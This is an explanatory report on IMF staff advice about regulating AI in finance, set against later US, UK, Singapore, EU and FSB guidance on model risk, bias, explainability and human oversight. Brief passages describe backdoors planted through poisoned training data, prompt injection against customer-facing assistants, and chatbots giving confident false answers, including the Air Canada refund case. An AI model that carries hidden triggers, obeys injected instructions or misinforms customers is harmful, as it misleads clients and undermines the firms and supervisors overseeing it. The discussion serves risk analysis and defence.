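# El Bachir Boukherouaa's advice on regulating and supervising AI in finance

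## The two IMF papers and what they recommend

El Bachir Boukherouaa is an official of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and advises them on economic and financial policy. He co-wrote two papers on artificial intelligence (AI) in finance. The first, published in October 2021, deals mostly with systems that predict or classify, such as those used to predict which borrowers will default or identify payments that look like fraud. The second, published in August 2023, deals with generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. Both contain advice for the public authorities that oversee banks and other financial firms, and for the firms themselves.

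### The authors and the standing of their advice

Boukherouaa's background is in technology. The AI Summit New York's speaker page for its December 2023 conference, *EL Bachir Boukherouaa*, listed him as chief of the Data and Economics Division in the IMF's IT department and as an expert on big data, machine learning and predictive analytics. His session on 6 December was about regulation. The agenda, *Revisiting Regulation* (2023), lists three questions for the panel: how the industry should handle explainability, data management, privacy, data security and third-party risk; whether broader regulation was coming; and what firms were doing to regulate themselves in the meantime. It doesn't include the panel's answers, so his advice has to come from the two papers.

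Boukherouaa wrote both papers with colleagues. Boukherouaa, Shabsigh and colleagues (2021) wrote *Powering the Digital Economy* for two IMF departments, Information Technology and Money and Capital Markets. Its title page credits Boukherouaa and Ghiath Shabsigh with preparing the paper "in collaboration with" six IMF colleagues. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa (2023) wrote the second paper, a 24-page note titled *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. Neither text records who drafted which passage, so nobody can separate Boukherouaa's share of the advice from his colleagues'.

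Both papers carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and "do not necessarily represent the views of the IMF", its Executive Board or its management. Their recommendations are not binding on banks or countries.

### Some terms

Boukherouaa and colleagues take AI to mean systems that can perform intellectual tasks that usually require human intelligence. Machine learning (ML) is the part of such a system that improves at a task with experience. Because AI and ML overlap so much, Boukherouaa and colleagues write "AI/ML". A typical example is a model that learns from a bank's past loans and gives each new applicant a credit score.

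Generative AI is the subset of AI/ML that creates new content. It relies mainly on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and then write new text one word at a time. A bank can later check a credit score against what the borrower did, but generated market analysis may contain errors that no repayment record will reveal.

A prudential supervisor is the public authority that checks whether banks and insurers are sound and well run. Britain's is the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises about 1,300 institutions, writes policies for them to follow and tries to reduce their chances of getting into financial difficulty, according to the Bank of England's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?*. The IMF has no such power over any bank and can only advise the authorities that have it.

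Principles-based guidance states the outcome a firm must reach and leaves the method to the firm. For example, it may say that a lending model must not discriminate unfairly and let the bank choose how to test for that. Most official writing on AI in finance in 2021 was either this general or more tentative. In *Beyond I, Robot*, Jeffery Yong (2021) told a US congressional task force that October that he and a co-author had reviewed 19 policy documents from 16 national or regional authorities and two international organisations, and that most were discussion papers or high-level principles. Yong worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and he described regulatory thinking on the subject as being at a very early stage.

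The last term is model risk management, meaning a firm's procedures for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models. Even a sound model can carry high risk if somebody misuses it. The 2026 guidance replaced a text from April 2011, so American banks had official guidance on model risk management ten years before the first IMF paper.

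Much of the advice in the two IMF papers fits the labels "model risk management" and "principles-based", though neither paper uses them. The labels help when comparing the advice with what supervisors wrote elsewhere.

### The 2021 risk profile

In an annex, Boukherouaa and colleagues sort the risks of AI/ML in finance by where they come from. Their table has 18 entries under five headings. In condensed form:

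| Source of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Data | Poor or missing data produce wrong results; private data leak; biased data lead to discrimination |
| Algorithm | The model misses a structural shift in the data; nobody can explain its decisions; it leaks data or discriminates; the firm puts it into use without adequate controls |
| Cybersecurity | People or software fail in ordinary ways; attackers corrupt the training data, mislead the running system with doctored inputs, or recover the training data or the model itself |
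| Technology management | The firm lacks the capacity to run the system and manage its risks; outside suppliers expose it to risks of their own |
| Systemic | A few providers become critical to the whole system; firms judge risks and grant credit alike; one wrong assessment spreads fast; technology outruns regulation |

Bias and privacy each appear under both data and algorithm. Cleaning the data does not remove every bias, because the researcher can also introduce one when deciding which features a model should use.

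The paper gives no probabilities for these risks and does not rank them. The table has no column for remedies. Most remedies appear in the policy chapter, often in a sentence or two near the end of a discussion, and the coverage is uneven. The paper makes a fairly concrete proposal for embedded bias, meaning systematic and unfair discrimination by a computer system. Technology management has a row in the annex but no section in the chapter, so firms learn that outsourcing is a risk but find little on what to do about it.

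### What the 2021 paper recommends

For financial firms:

- Firms that make significant use of AI/ML, particularly in lending and risk management, should draw up and carry out plans to detect and reduce bias, within their existing framework for operational risk.
- Firms should be cautious about using AI/ML to decide whom to lend to, and should build "robust validation and monitoring processes". The same sentence addresses supervisors.
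- Those who develop AI/ML systems should check them for bias, corrupted data, other security weaknesses and poor performance. The checks should follow good software practice, with separation of duties and constant monitoring.

For regulators and supervisors:

- The financial sector needs "clear minimum standards and guidelines", together with more effort to secure technical skills.
- It also needs regulatory guidance on explainability, the degree to which people can show how a model's inputs led to its output. Regulators could explore asking for more of it where a model's decisions have more impact.
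- Regulators could extend cybersecurity requirements to attacks specific to AI/ML. Both the providers and the users of such systems should have to prepare defences.
- Authorities should build up their own capacity, recruit experts, communicate better with outside stakeholders and expand consumer education. They will also need to strengthen monitoring and prudential oversight.

For governments:

- Privacy law needs an update that holds AI/ML systems and their data sources to higher standards.
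- A broader framework for the governance and ethical use of AI could help against bias.
- Work on AI in finance should form part of a national AI strategy that involves all the relevant public and private bodies. About 60 countries had such a strategy by then.
- Countries should share knowledge and coordinate, so that less-developed economies benefit too.

Some recommendations are worded more strongly than others. Firms "should" have bias plans, but regulators only "could" extend the cybersecurity rules, and they "could explore the possibility" of different levels of explainability. Some of the advice also leaves unclear who should act on it. Minimum standards, for example, might come from a national regulator, an international body or a legislature.

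Boukherouaa and colleagues refer to principles that others had already published rather than writing the standards themselves: the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Union, the 2019 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and texts by the financial authorities of Singapore, the Netherlands and Hong Kong from 2018 and 2019. A minimum standard is normally a requirement that a firm either meets or misses, whereas a high-level principle states aims, so two banks can both claim to honour it while doing quite different things. Boukherouaa and colleagues do not discuss this difference. They report that some jurisdictions had taken a broad approach to AI/ML while others had concluded that existing rules were enough, and they leave that disagreement open. Their call for minimum standards is best read as a call for some common minimum, with its strictness and legal form still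 to be settled.

### What the 2023 note adds

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa expected regulatory policy on generative AI to take time, and they asked for "interim actions" until it arrived.

For financial firms:

- Generative AI belongs in recommendations, advice and analysis. People should make the decisions and assume responsibility for them.
- A firm that acts on generated output should be able to understand how the system produced it and what the system's limits are.
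- Human judgement will need to complement generative AI where a firm uses it to monitor transactions.
- All use needs "close human supervision", in proportion to the risk. The authors contrast AI that supplies analysis with AI that can make and execute decisions itself.

For prudential supervisors:

- Supervisors should strengthen their institutional capacity and watch the technology more intensively, with close attention to how financial firms apply it.
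- To do so, they should communicate better with public and private stakeholders and work with other jurisdictions, both in their region and beyond.

The note has no separate recommendations for governments. It supplements the earlier paper and does not replace it. A footnote refers readers to the 2021 paper for the governance of AI development, on the ground that the issues are broadly similar. A firm following the advice on generative AI would therefore need both documents.

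The later paper's main addition is human oversight of what firms do with AI. The 2021 paper discussed human judgement only in relation to officials. Supervisors who used AI/ML in their own work would still have to decide for themselves, and central banks should keep policymaking "subject to good judgment". For banks, it called for validation, monitoring and separation of duties, all of which require people, but it did not explicitly demand that a person be able to correct or stop the system. Other authorities had already recognised the need for human intervention. In the month the 2021 paper appeared, Yong told Congress that the documents he had reviewed acknowledged this need for both traditional and AI models, and that for AI the stated purpose was to prevent unfair or unethical outcomes.

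### From welcome to caution

The 2021 paper says regulators should "broadly welcome" the advance of AI/ML in finance while preparing to capture its benefits and limit its risks. It links this advice to the Bali Fintech Agenda, a 2018 IMF and World Bank document that urged national authorities to embrace financial technology. It also cites a survey in which 77 percent of financial institutions expected AI to be of high or very high importance to their business within two years.

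By August 2023 the corresponding sentence had changed, with Shabsigh and Boukherouaa writing that generative AI holds "great promise" but "should be approached with caution". At that point, ChatGPT had been public for less than nine months, Italy had temporarily banned it over privacy concerns, and several of the largest American banks had reportedly barred staff from using it.

The difference between the papers reflects a change in the technology they covered rather than a change in the authors' view of AI. The case for caution in 2023 rested on features that a credit-scoring model mostly lacks: generative systems can produce plausible falsehoods, and tracing their answers back to sources is extremely difficult. The authors had already urged caution on AI/ML in lending in 2021, and they ended that paper by warning of unexpected pitfalls. But the recommended starting point for regulators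 shifted from accepting AI while preparing for trouble to being wary of it and keeping people closely involved.

The IMF's leadership has since become more worried about the financial system as a whole. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), the Fund's head, warned that a major cyberattack on payments, trading or access to deposits could cause immediate losses and undermine confidence.

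### How people took up the advice

The quickest to take up the recommendations was someone inside the IMF. Within days of the paper's publication, Tobias Adrian (2021), then director of the Monetary and Capital Markets Department, repeated the main ones in *AI and Regtech*, a speech to an online workshop on 29 October 2021: a broad welcome for AI in finance, clear minimum standards, technical skills and international cooperation. ("Regtech" is technology that firms use to meet regulatory requirements.) Adrian's position gave the speech more weight than a staff paper, but his department had co-issued the paper, so the speech was not an independent endorsement. The paper calls for technical skills without specifying whose, and Adrian asked for them both in the authorities and in the institutions they supervise. He also raised the prospect of a closed loop in which AI applications communicate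 directly with one another to grant credit, manage risk, check compliance, supervise and order remedies.

Central Banking's *Generative AI has ‘broad systemic implications’* reported the 2023 note as a call for regulators to act now. Mayer Brown's *Generative AI and the financial services industry* (2023), a law firm's summary for clients, passed on the advice about human supervision and stronger supervisory capacity, but attributed it to "the IMF", which the disclaimer warns against. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, went a little beyond the note in concluding that a risk assessment for generative AI should cover how the system responds to biased input from its users, as well as bias in its data and design.

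This is evidence that people read the advice, but not that any supervisor or bank changed its practice because of it. Even within the IMF, later use could be selective. The IMF's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* cited the 2021 paper to support the point that AI can make financial institutions more efficient and productive.

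## Setting standards for AI models in lending and risk management

A bank that wants to follow the 2021 advice on AI models has to gather it from different parts of the paper, which covers development controls under robustness, bias plans under embedded bias, and validation in a box about credit. Boukherouaa and colleagues name these controls but not the documents that would prove a bank has them, so a supervisor has to work out which documents to ask for.

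### Building the model

Boukherouaa and colleagues recommend a software practice that includes quality control at every stage of development, testing and deployment. Under separation of duties, the person who writes a model does not also approve it, because a developer who has spent months on a model will usually want to see it launched and may review it too leniently.

A supervisor could ask who built the model, who tested it, who approved it, what changed after the tests, and who could alter the training data. Boukherouaa and colleagues warn that an attacker who corrupts the data can hide behaviour in the model that only a special input will trigger, and that ordinary diagnostic tests may miss it.

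Boukherouaa and colleagues don't specify how separate the duties of developing and testing models must be. A large bank can have a department for testing models, but at a small lender with three analysts, the tester may report to the same manager as the developer. They also want the process to be agile, but don't explain whether agility or separation should take priority when a team wants to release an update quickly.

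### Planning for bias

Making the bias plan part of operational risk management, alongside a firm's procedures for fraud, system failures and staff errors, establishes who is responsible for bias and whom they report to.

Data can bias a model in two ways. It may underrepresent a group, in which case a loan model tends to favour the better-represented groups because its predictions about them are less uncertain. It may also reflect past prejudice. Boukherouaa and colleagues give the example of an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from hiring decisions favouring men and penalised any résumé containing the word "women".

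They suggest that a plan could include:

- assurances that the algorithm does not systematically produce biased decisions
- disclosure of data sources
- awareness of factors in the data that might cause bias
- tools for monitoring and evaluation
- an account of how the firm will comply with existing anti-discrimination rules.

A supervisor would want approval rates and prices for each group, before and after launch, and a record of what the firm did about any gap. But the paper does not specify which groups to compare, which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. The choice of measure matters because the same model can look fair on one and unfair on another. Statisticians have shown that when two groups default at different rates, an imperfect model cannot have the same share of defaulters among the people it approves in each group and also reject good borrowers and accept bad ones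 at the same rates in each. A firm could therefore choose the measure on which its model looks best.

In practice, a lender also can't compare ethnic groups if privacy law stops it from recording ethnicity. This year's amendments to the EU's AI Act loosen this constraint somewhat by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

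Boukherouaa and colleagues don't assume that people would do better than AI models, and they cite research arguing that outsiders can scrutinise an algorithm's decisions more closely than a person's. An auditor can run a thousand altered applications through a model and see which changes reverse its decision, which would be hard to do with a loan officer.

### Explaining decisions in proportion to their impact

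Boukherouaa and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that models with more impact should be more explainable. A model that sorts incoming mail would then need little explanation, while one used to decide mortgage applications should come with reasons for each refusal. However, they don't define impact. A model for small consumer loans may barely affect a bank's capital but matter a great deal to a family denied a loan.

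Boukherouaa and his coauthors don't ask for a full explanation of every model because they see a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. A linear model adds up weighted factors, such as income and existing debt, and anyone can read the weights. A more flexible model has many more parameters and can capture patterns that the linear model misses, but nobody can tell from the parameters how it reached a result. As evidence that the gain can be large, they cite research in which machine learning reduced banks' losses on delinquent customers by up to 25 percent. They also note that outsiders may be able to manipulate a well-explained model more easily.

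The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the trade-off in 2019, arguing that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables, which most credit files contain. A supervisor can ask the bank to build a simple model on the same data and show how much accuracy it would lose, without having to settle the general question.

Boukherouaa and colleagues describe five ways to explain a model:

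- Use a readable model from the start, such as a linear model or a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions.
- During development, change the inputs and see how the output responds. This can reveal unintended bias, but it has limited use once the model is running.
- After launch, approximate the model's behaviour around a single case. One such method, Shapley values, divides the gap between an applicant's score and the average score among the inputs, so the bank can tell the applicant how much each one counted.
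- Fit a simple "surrogate" model to the complex model's predictions, and use it to explain the complex model's general behaviour.
- Train further models on repeated small changes to the inputs and the resulting outputs, to work out how the original reaches its decisions.

A surrogate lets a bank keep its accurate model and show the supervisor a readable one. But Boukherouaa and colleagues caution that a surrogate is not guaranteed to fully mimic the original while staying reasonably simple. If it agrees with the real model on 95 percent of applicants, its explanation is wrong for the other 5 percent, who may well be the borderline applicants who most want a reason. A supervisor should therefore ask how often the two models disagree, and for whom. The paper gives no minimum level of agreement.

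### Validation and monitoring

The 2021 paper offers little on validating models before use beyond a call for "robust" processes in lending. Its technical annex is more useful because it explains overfitting, where a model can do very well on the data it learned from and badly on new data. A developer may therefore prefer a model that scores worse in training but continues to perform well on new data. The supervisor should ask for results on loans that were not in the training data, ideally including some from a later period and some from a downturn. The paper doesn't set an acceptable error rate or address whether a bank may launch a model before validation is complete.

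Boukherouaa and colleagues base their case for monitoring models after launch on evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. They report that aggregate US credit scores improved during its acute phase, despite record job losses and rising defaults. They attribute this to temporary relief measures that the algorithms did not capture. For example, a borrower who lost her job but was allowed to pause her payments would have no missed payments on record, and a model trained before the pandemic would count that as a sign of financial health.

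This is good evidence that a reliable signal can stop working within weeks, but weaker evidence about AI in particular, because a traditional scorecard using the same payment records would have made the same mistake. Boukherouaa and colleagues also do not say how much the errors cost any lender.

The paper calls for "constant monitoring" but does not specify what should trigger action. A supervisor could ask which signals a bank tracks, how far they may drift before someone acts, and who has authority to suspend the model.

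### An invented example

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 3 percent of 10,000 loans will default, but 6 percent do. If each default costs the lender 5,000 euros, the 300 extra defaults cost it 1.5 million euros more than it expected. These figures are invented.

Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain this. If defaults were independent and the true rate were 3 percent, the count would typically vary by about 17 in either direction. But borrowers often default together in a recession, so the supervisor still has to find out whether the model was badly built or the economy changed after launch.

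The same model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 420 of 1,000 in another. The approval rates are 60 and 42 percent, a ratio of 0.70. Under a well-known rule of thumb in US employment practice, from guidelines issued in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender would have had to approve 480 people in the second group to reach four-fifths.

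The ratio cannot show why the gap exists. The second group may have lower incomes or more debt, or the model may be penalising it for something irrelevant to repayment. So a low ratio is a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination.

The IMF paper sets neither such a threshold nor a limit on forecasting errors. Even if the lender had a bias plan, used different people to develop and approve the model, and monitored it every day, it would still have no way of knowing whether 0.70 or a doubled default rate counts as a failure.

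### Guidance from before and soon after the 2021 paper

The principles that Boukherouaa and colleagues cite don't supply the missing numbers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in November 2018. Under the fairness principles, firms should not systematically disadvantage groups unless they can justify it. The Dutch central bank followed in July 2019 with a discussion document that added soundness and skills to a similar list. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's principles of November 2019 are closer to a set of controls for banks, covering validation, continuing monitoring and an "appropriate" level of explainability, a term as imprecise as "depending on the impact".

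The American guidance of April 2011 covered validation in more detail than any of these. The Federal Reserve, which calls it SR 11-7, issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's summary (2011) divided validation into three parts: evaluating whether the model's design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. That is a better test of separated duties than an organisation chart, because it covers whether the critics have any influence.

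In the example, comparing predictions with outcomes would have exposed the doubled default rate. The 2021 paper mainly adds the bias plan, explainability and the defences against attacks on training data to this older approach. A bank following SR 11-7 would already have had most of the procedures needed for its other recommendations.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. These banks must sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity. When they assess complexity, they may consider poor explainability and possible bias. This comes close to the 2021 idea of scaling explainability to impact, but it relies on how each bank classifies its own models.

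### Where the rules stand in 2026

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. It also covers the timing of validation, which the IMF paper left open. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it gives more attention to the model's limitations and applies suitable controls, such as limits on use. The guidance is flexible on explainability, letting a bank use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others where examining its theory is impractical.

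The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although it may be relevant to smaller ones with unusually complex models. It isn't binding, and the regulators state that it contains no "enforceable standards" and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The FDIC, the third agency involved, makes a slightly narrower promise in its summary, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), which rules out criticism for non-compliance "alone". Under a footnote in the guidance, the regulators may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who objected to the invented lender's losses would have to show one of these, because a departure from the guidance would not be enough.

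The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In November, the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners (2026). The guidance still covers other AI models, including ordinary machine-learning credit scores.

The 2026 guidance does not cover bias or mention discrimination, so a US bank has to look to anti-discrimination law for the part of the 2021 advice that concerns bias. Its definition of model risk covers only adverse financial consequences, whereas in its 2011 cover letter the Federal Reserve warned of "adverse consequences (including financial loss)" from bad models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

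Singapore, by contrast, has written guidelines specifically for AI. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS issued them on 7 October 2026 and that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risk with clear lines of accountability. Firms must also manage the risk throughout a system's life, but Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they may tailor their approach to their own risk profile.

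None of this applies yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a database of regulation, gives 7 October 2027 as the start date for oversight and risk management systems. Life cycle controls, the part closest to the IMF paper's advice on models, follow on 7 October 2028. In the meantime, firms can use a handbook with case studies that MAS developed with a consortium of 24 firms and published in March 2026. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* describes the draft guidelines as a complement to the 2018 principles, so those principles also keep a role.

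The EU regulates through binding law, the AI Act. According to the leasing industry body Leaseurope, the Act classes AI systems used to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. The category covers natural persons, so a model that scores only companies falls outside it. High-risk systems must meet extensive requirements on documentation, risk management and control, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

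The EU has postponed the start of these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and Orrick confirmed in late July that the amendment was in force. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes for the change, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The stated reason was to have the necessary standards and support measures in place first.

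### Principles or binding rules

The US agencies make the usual argument for principles, that a practice that works at one bank may be wrong for another with different risks or a different use for the same model. The law firm Davis Polk describes their 2026 guidance as "more principles-based" than the text it replaced. In Singapore, MAS reported "strong support" for a principles-based approach among respondents to its consultation, though firms facing new obligations have an obvious reason to prefer flexible ones.

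Supporters also argue that principles adapt to new technology, but the record is mixed. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, and its three-part test of a model still made sense at the end, even though banks had moved from simple scorecards to machine learning. Yet when the US agencies rewrote it, they left out generative AI because it was changing so fast, while Singapore's guidelines cover it. That exclusion is hard to explain if principles adapt as well as their supporters claim.

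The argument against principles is that they are hard to enforce. A bank can disregard the American text, for example, without being criticized for that alone. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that AI principles lack proven methods for putting them into practice and strong mechanisms for holding developers to account. EU legislators acted on a similar view when they made credit scoring subject to law. Boukherouaa and colleagues also lean toward this view in calling for minimum standards.

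Binding law can be slow to take effect. The EU's credit-scoring requirements will arrive sixteen months late because the technical standards they depend on weren't ready. Non-binding guidance that examiners already use may do more for borrowers in the meantime.

The two approaches are also less distinct than they sound. The legal publisher Conventus Law carried an assessment that Singapore's draft is generally less prescriptive than the AI Act but has detailed controls that would probably require major compliance work. And a binding rule can be as vague as a principle. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio between groups' approval rates. From December 2027, the invented lender would have to document its testing and address any bias it found. A supervisor who wanted a ratio of 0.70 to trigger an investigation would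 still have to set that figure separately.

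## Deciding what generative AI may do and who checks it

A bank can't test generated text against repayment records the way it tests a credit model, and US regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 model guidance. In 2023, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa proposed a different kind of safeguard, which was to let generative AI give advice but leave decisions to people.

### Reasons for caution

The most immediate risk is that an employee leaks a client's accounts to another company by pasting them into a public chatbot. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa warned that client details could then leak out further, because public systems at the time trained on users' inputs unless users opted out. Opting out seemed to limit the system's responses, though Shabsigh and Boukherouaa couldn't tell by how much.

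Bias is also harder to control in generative AI than in a credit model. A lender can choose which past loans its credit model learns from, but nobody can sift the huge range of online text used to train a language model in the same way. The wording of a question can also add bias. The authors expected companies to adapt the tricks they use to raise their search rankings to influence what models learn. A bank that asked a model for a profile of a company might then receive that company's marketing.

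Generative AI can also give confident false answers, usually called hallucinations. A language model generates text word by word, with no step that checks the result against the facts, so it can produce a made-up figure, and a defense of it when a user objects. The note's examples include a wrong risk report and a chatbot that offers a customer an unsuitable product.

Banks have to explain their decisions to supervisors, and AI-generated text makes this difficult because people can rarely trace a sentence back to the data behind it. Even after checking a figure against a company's accounts, an analyst can't reliably find out where the model got it.

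Finally, outsiders can manipulate these systems by planting misleading material in the training data, or by writing prompts that get around a system's rules or add their own instructions. A customer-service assistant is exposed to this because anyone can write to it.

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa list some partial remedies in an appendix, such as connecting the model to a structured store of facts or training it further on the firm's own data. But they give no error rates, so a bank can't tell from the note whether to expect one wrong answer in ten or one in ten thousand. The amount of checking needed depends heavily on that rate.

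### Public and enterprise systems

A public system is open to everyone on the provider's standard terms, while an enterprise system is set up for one firm, often with that firm's own documents. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa thought enterprise systems could protect data better than public ones and, with more focused and transparent training data, produce fewer made-up answers.

But they didn't regard enterprise systems as safe. An enterprise system may still collect personal information from the internet without the required consent. Its smaller, more focused data set is also easier to corrupt deliberately.

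The note warns in half a sentence that enterprise systems "may not be cost efficient" for small firms. It gives no prices, but the reason is presumably that small firms have fewer employees over whom to spread fixed costs. A private system with a hypothetical fixed cost of 500,000 euros a year would cost 10 euros per employee at a bank with 50,000 staff and 10,000 euros per employee at a firm with 50.

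This argument was already weakening when the note came out. In March 2023, OpenAI had stopped training its models by default on data that businesses sent through its pay-per-use programming interface, so a small firm could get better data terms without building anything. It would still need somebody to read the contract, set up access and check the output, and those costs aren't much lower for a small firm than for a large one.

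### The line between advice and decisions

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa base their central rule on the claim that generative AI produces text rather than decisions. But they also ask for supervision "commensurate with the risks", including for systems that execute decisions themselves.

Those two positions don't fully agree. A rule that only people may decide would prohibit a system that executes its own decisions, however closely somebody watches it, while a rule that supervision rises with risk might allow such a system under tight control. The note doesn't settle which reading applies.

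A bank might start by having an AI customer-service assistant draft replies for a clerk to edit and send. If a customer complains that the bank charged a 40-euro fee twice, the assistant drafts an apology. The rule clearly allows this, but the clerk still has to check what the draft promises.

Next, the bank lets the assistant recommend refunds. It proposes returning 40 euros, and the clerk approves. The clerk still formally makes the decision, but a clerk who spends three minutes on each case handles 160 in an eight-hour day and may begin to approve whatever the assistant recommends.

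Then the bank lets the assistant pay the refunds itself. The language model may be the same one that drafted the apologies. The bank has only added permission to move money, but a mistake now costs money before anyone sees it. Under the strict reading, the rule forbids this. Under the looser one, the rule allows it only with much better controls.

A chatbot's text can create obligations for a firm even when the chatbot has no authority to make decisions. Air Canada had given its website chatbot no such authority, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after the chatbot misinformed them about refunds on bereavement fares.

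### How much checking is enough

In an invented example, the assistant handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 2 percent of them, or 200, wrong. Each check takes three minutes, and the checkers catch 75 percent of the errors in the responses they review.

| Who checks what | Errors that pass | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| People check every request | 50 | 500 |
| People check a random 10 percent | 185 | 50 |
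| People check the riskiest 10 percent | 125 | 50 |

The last row also assumes that the riskiest tenth of requests contains half the errors. If it does, the bank prevents five times as many errors as it would with random checks taking the same 50 hours, which is the practical reason to supervise in proportion to risk. Random checks are still useful because they show the bank how often the assistant goes wrong in cases that nobody thought risky.

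This depends on the 75 percent figure, and experiments suggest that people can do much worse. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues ran a trial with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. One part used a business problem that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to get wrong because the answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84 percent of the consultants who worked without AI solved it, compared with 70 percent of those who had GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who had also received a short training in how to use it.

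Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested more directly that year whether people catch AI errors. They had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced did so only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent.

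Checking a refund against a list of fees is easier than reading a mammogram, so these numbers don't apply directly to the bank's clerks. But the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in about a quarter of cases, and a clerk who sees one in fifty has more reason to stop looking. If the clerks caught only 20 percent of errors, they would miss 160 of the 200, even though the bank paid for 500 hours of checks.

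Requiring people to make the decisions isn't enough. A bank also has to measure whether its checkers catch errors, for example by adding known errors to the work they check. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa ask for close supervision but don't ask for any test of how well the supervisors do it.

### Guidance from 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 37 percent of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and described customers getting stuck in repetitive exchanges without reaching a person. It also warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise a dispute. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa cite the bureau to support the point that using a chatbot doesn't excuse a bank from its legal duties.

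They also observe that customers may not realise they are talking to a machine, but they don't recommend that firms tell customers or give them a way to reach a person. In an August 2024 circular, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to disclose their use of generative AI to customers and, where feasible, to let them opt out or ask for human intervention. It also told banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stage of customer-facing use. This is close to the IMF rule, but Hong Kong tied it to a stage of deployment and so left room to relax it.

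The OECD's December 2023 paper on generative AI in finance covers much the same risks as the IMF note. It also favours human involvement, especially in decisions with serious consequences for customers, such as lending.

### What financial firms now use

Since then, firms have moved from chatbots towards AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps themselves. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, addressed *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA sees firms moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them. The FCA is most worried about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The Asian Banker's *Financial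 Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* also describes banks as already running agents.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, judges in its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that AI adoption has accelerated since 2024, with international banks, large trading firms and payment companies among the more advanced adopters. Banks are quickly adopting AI in areas such as fraud detection and document processing, but remain more cautious about using it for core financial decisions.

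The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed British financial firms in 2024 and found that three-quarters used AI, but only about 2 percent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Under the IMF's distinction between AI that advises and AI that decides, most firms were then still using it for advice. The 2026 reports suggest that some have started to let it decide.

### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

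The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The 12 practices ask financial firms to:

1. align AI with the firm's strategy and appetite for risk, under the oversight of the board and senior managers
2. make clear who is accountable for AI
3. bring AI risks into existing risk management and keep records of where the firm uses AI
4. update skills and controls as the technology changes
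5. assess the importance and risk of each use, before launch and afterwards
6. choose models that suit the task and its risks
7. keep data accurate, complete, reliable and secure
8. prefer explainable models where feasible, and add other controls where not
9. test and monitor performance
10. match human oversight to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use
11. manage cyber risks specific to AI
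12. manage the risks of relying on outside AI providers.

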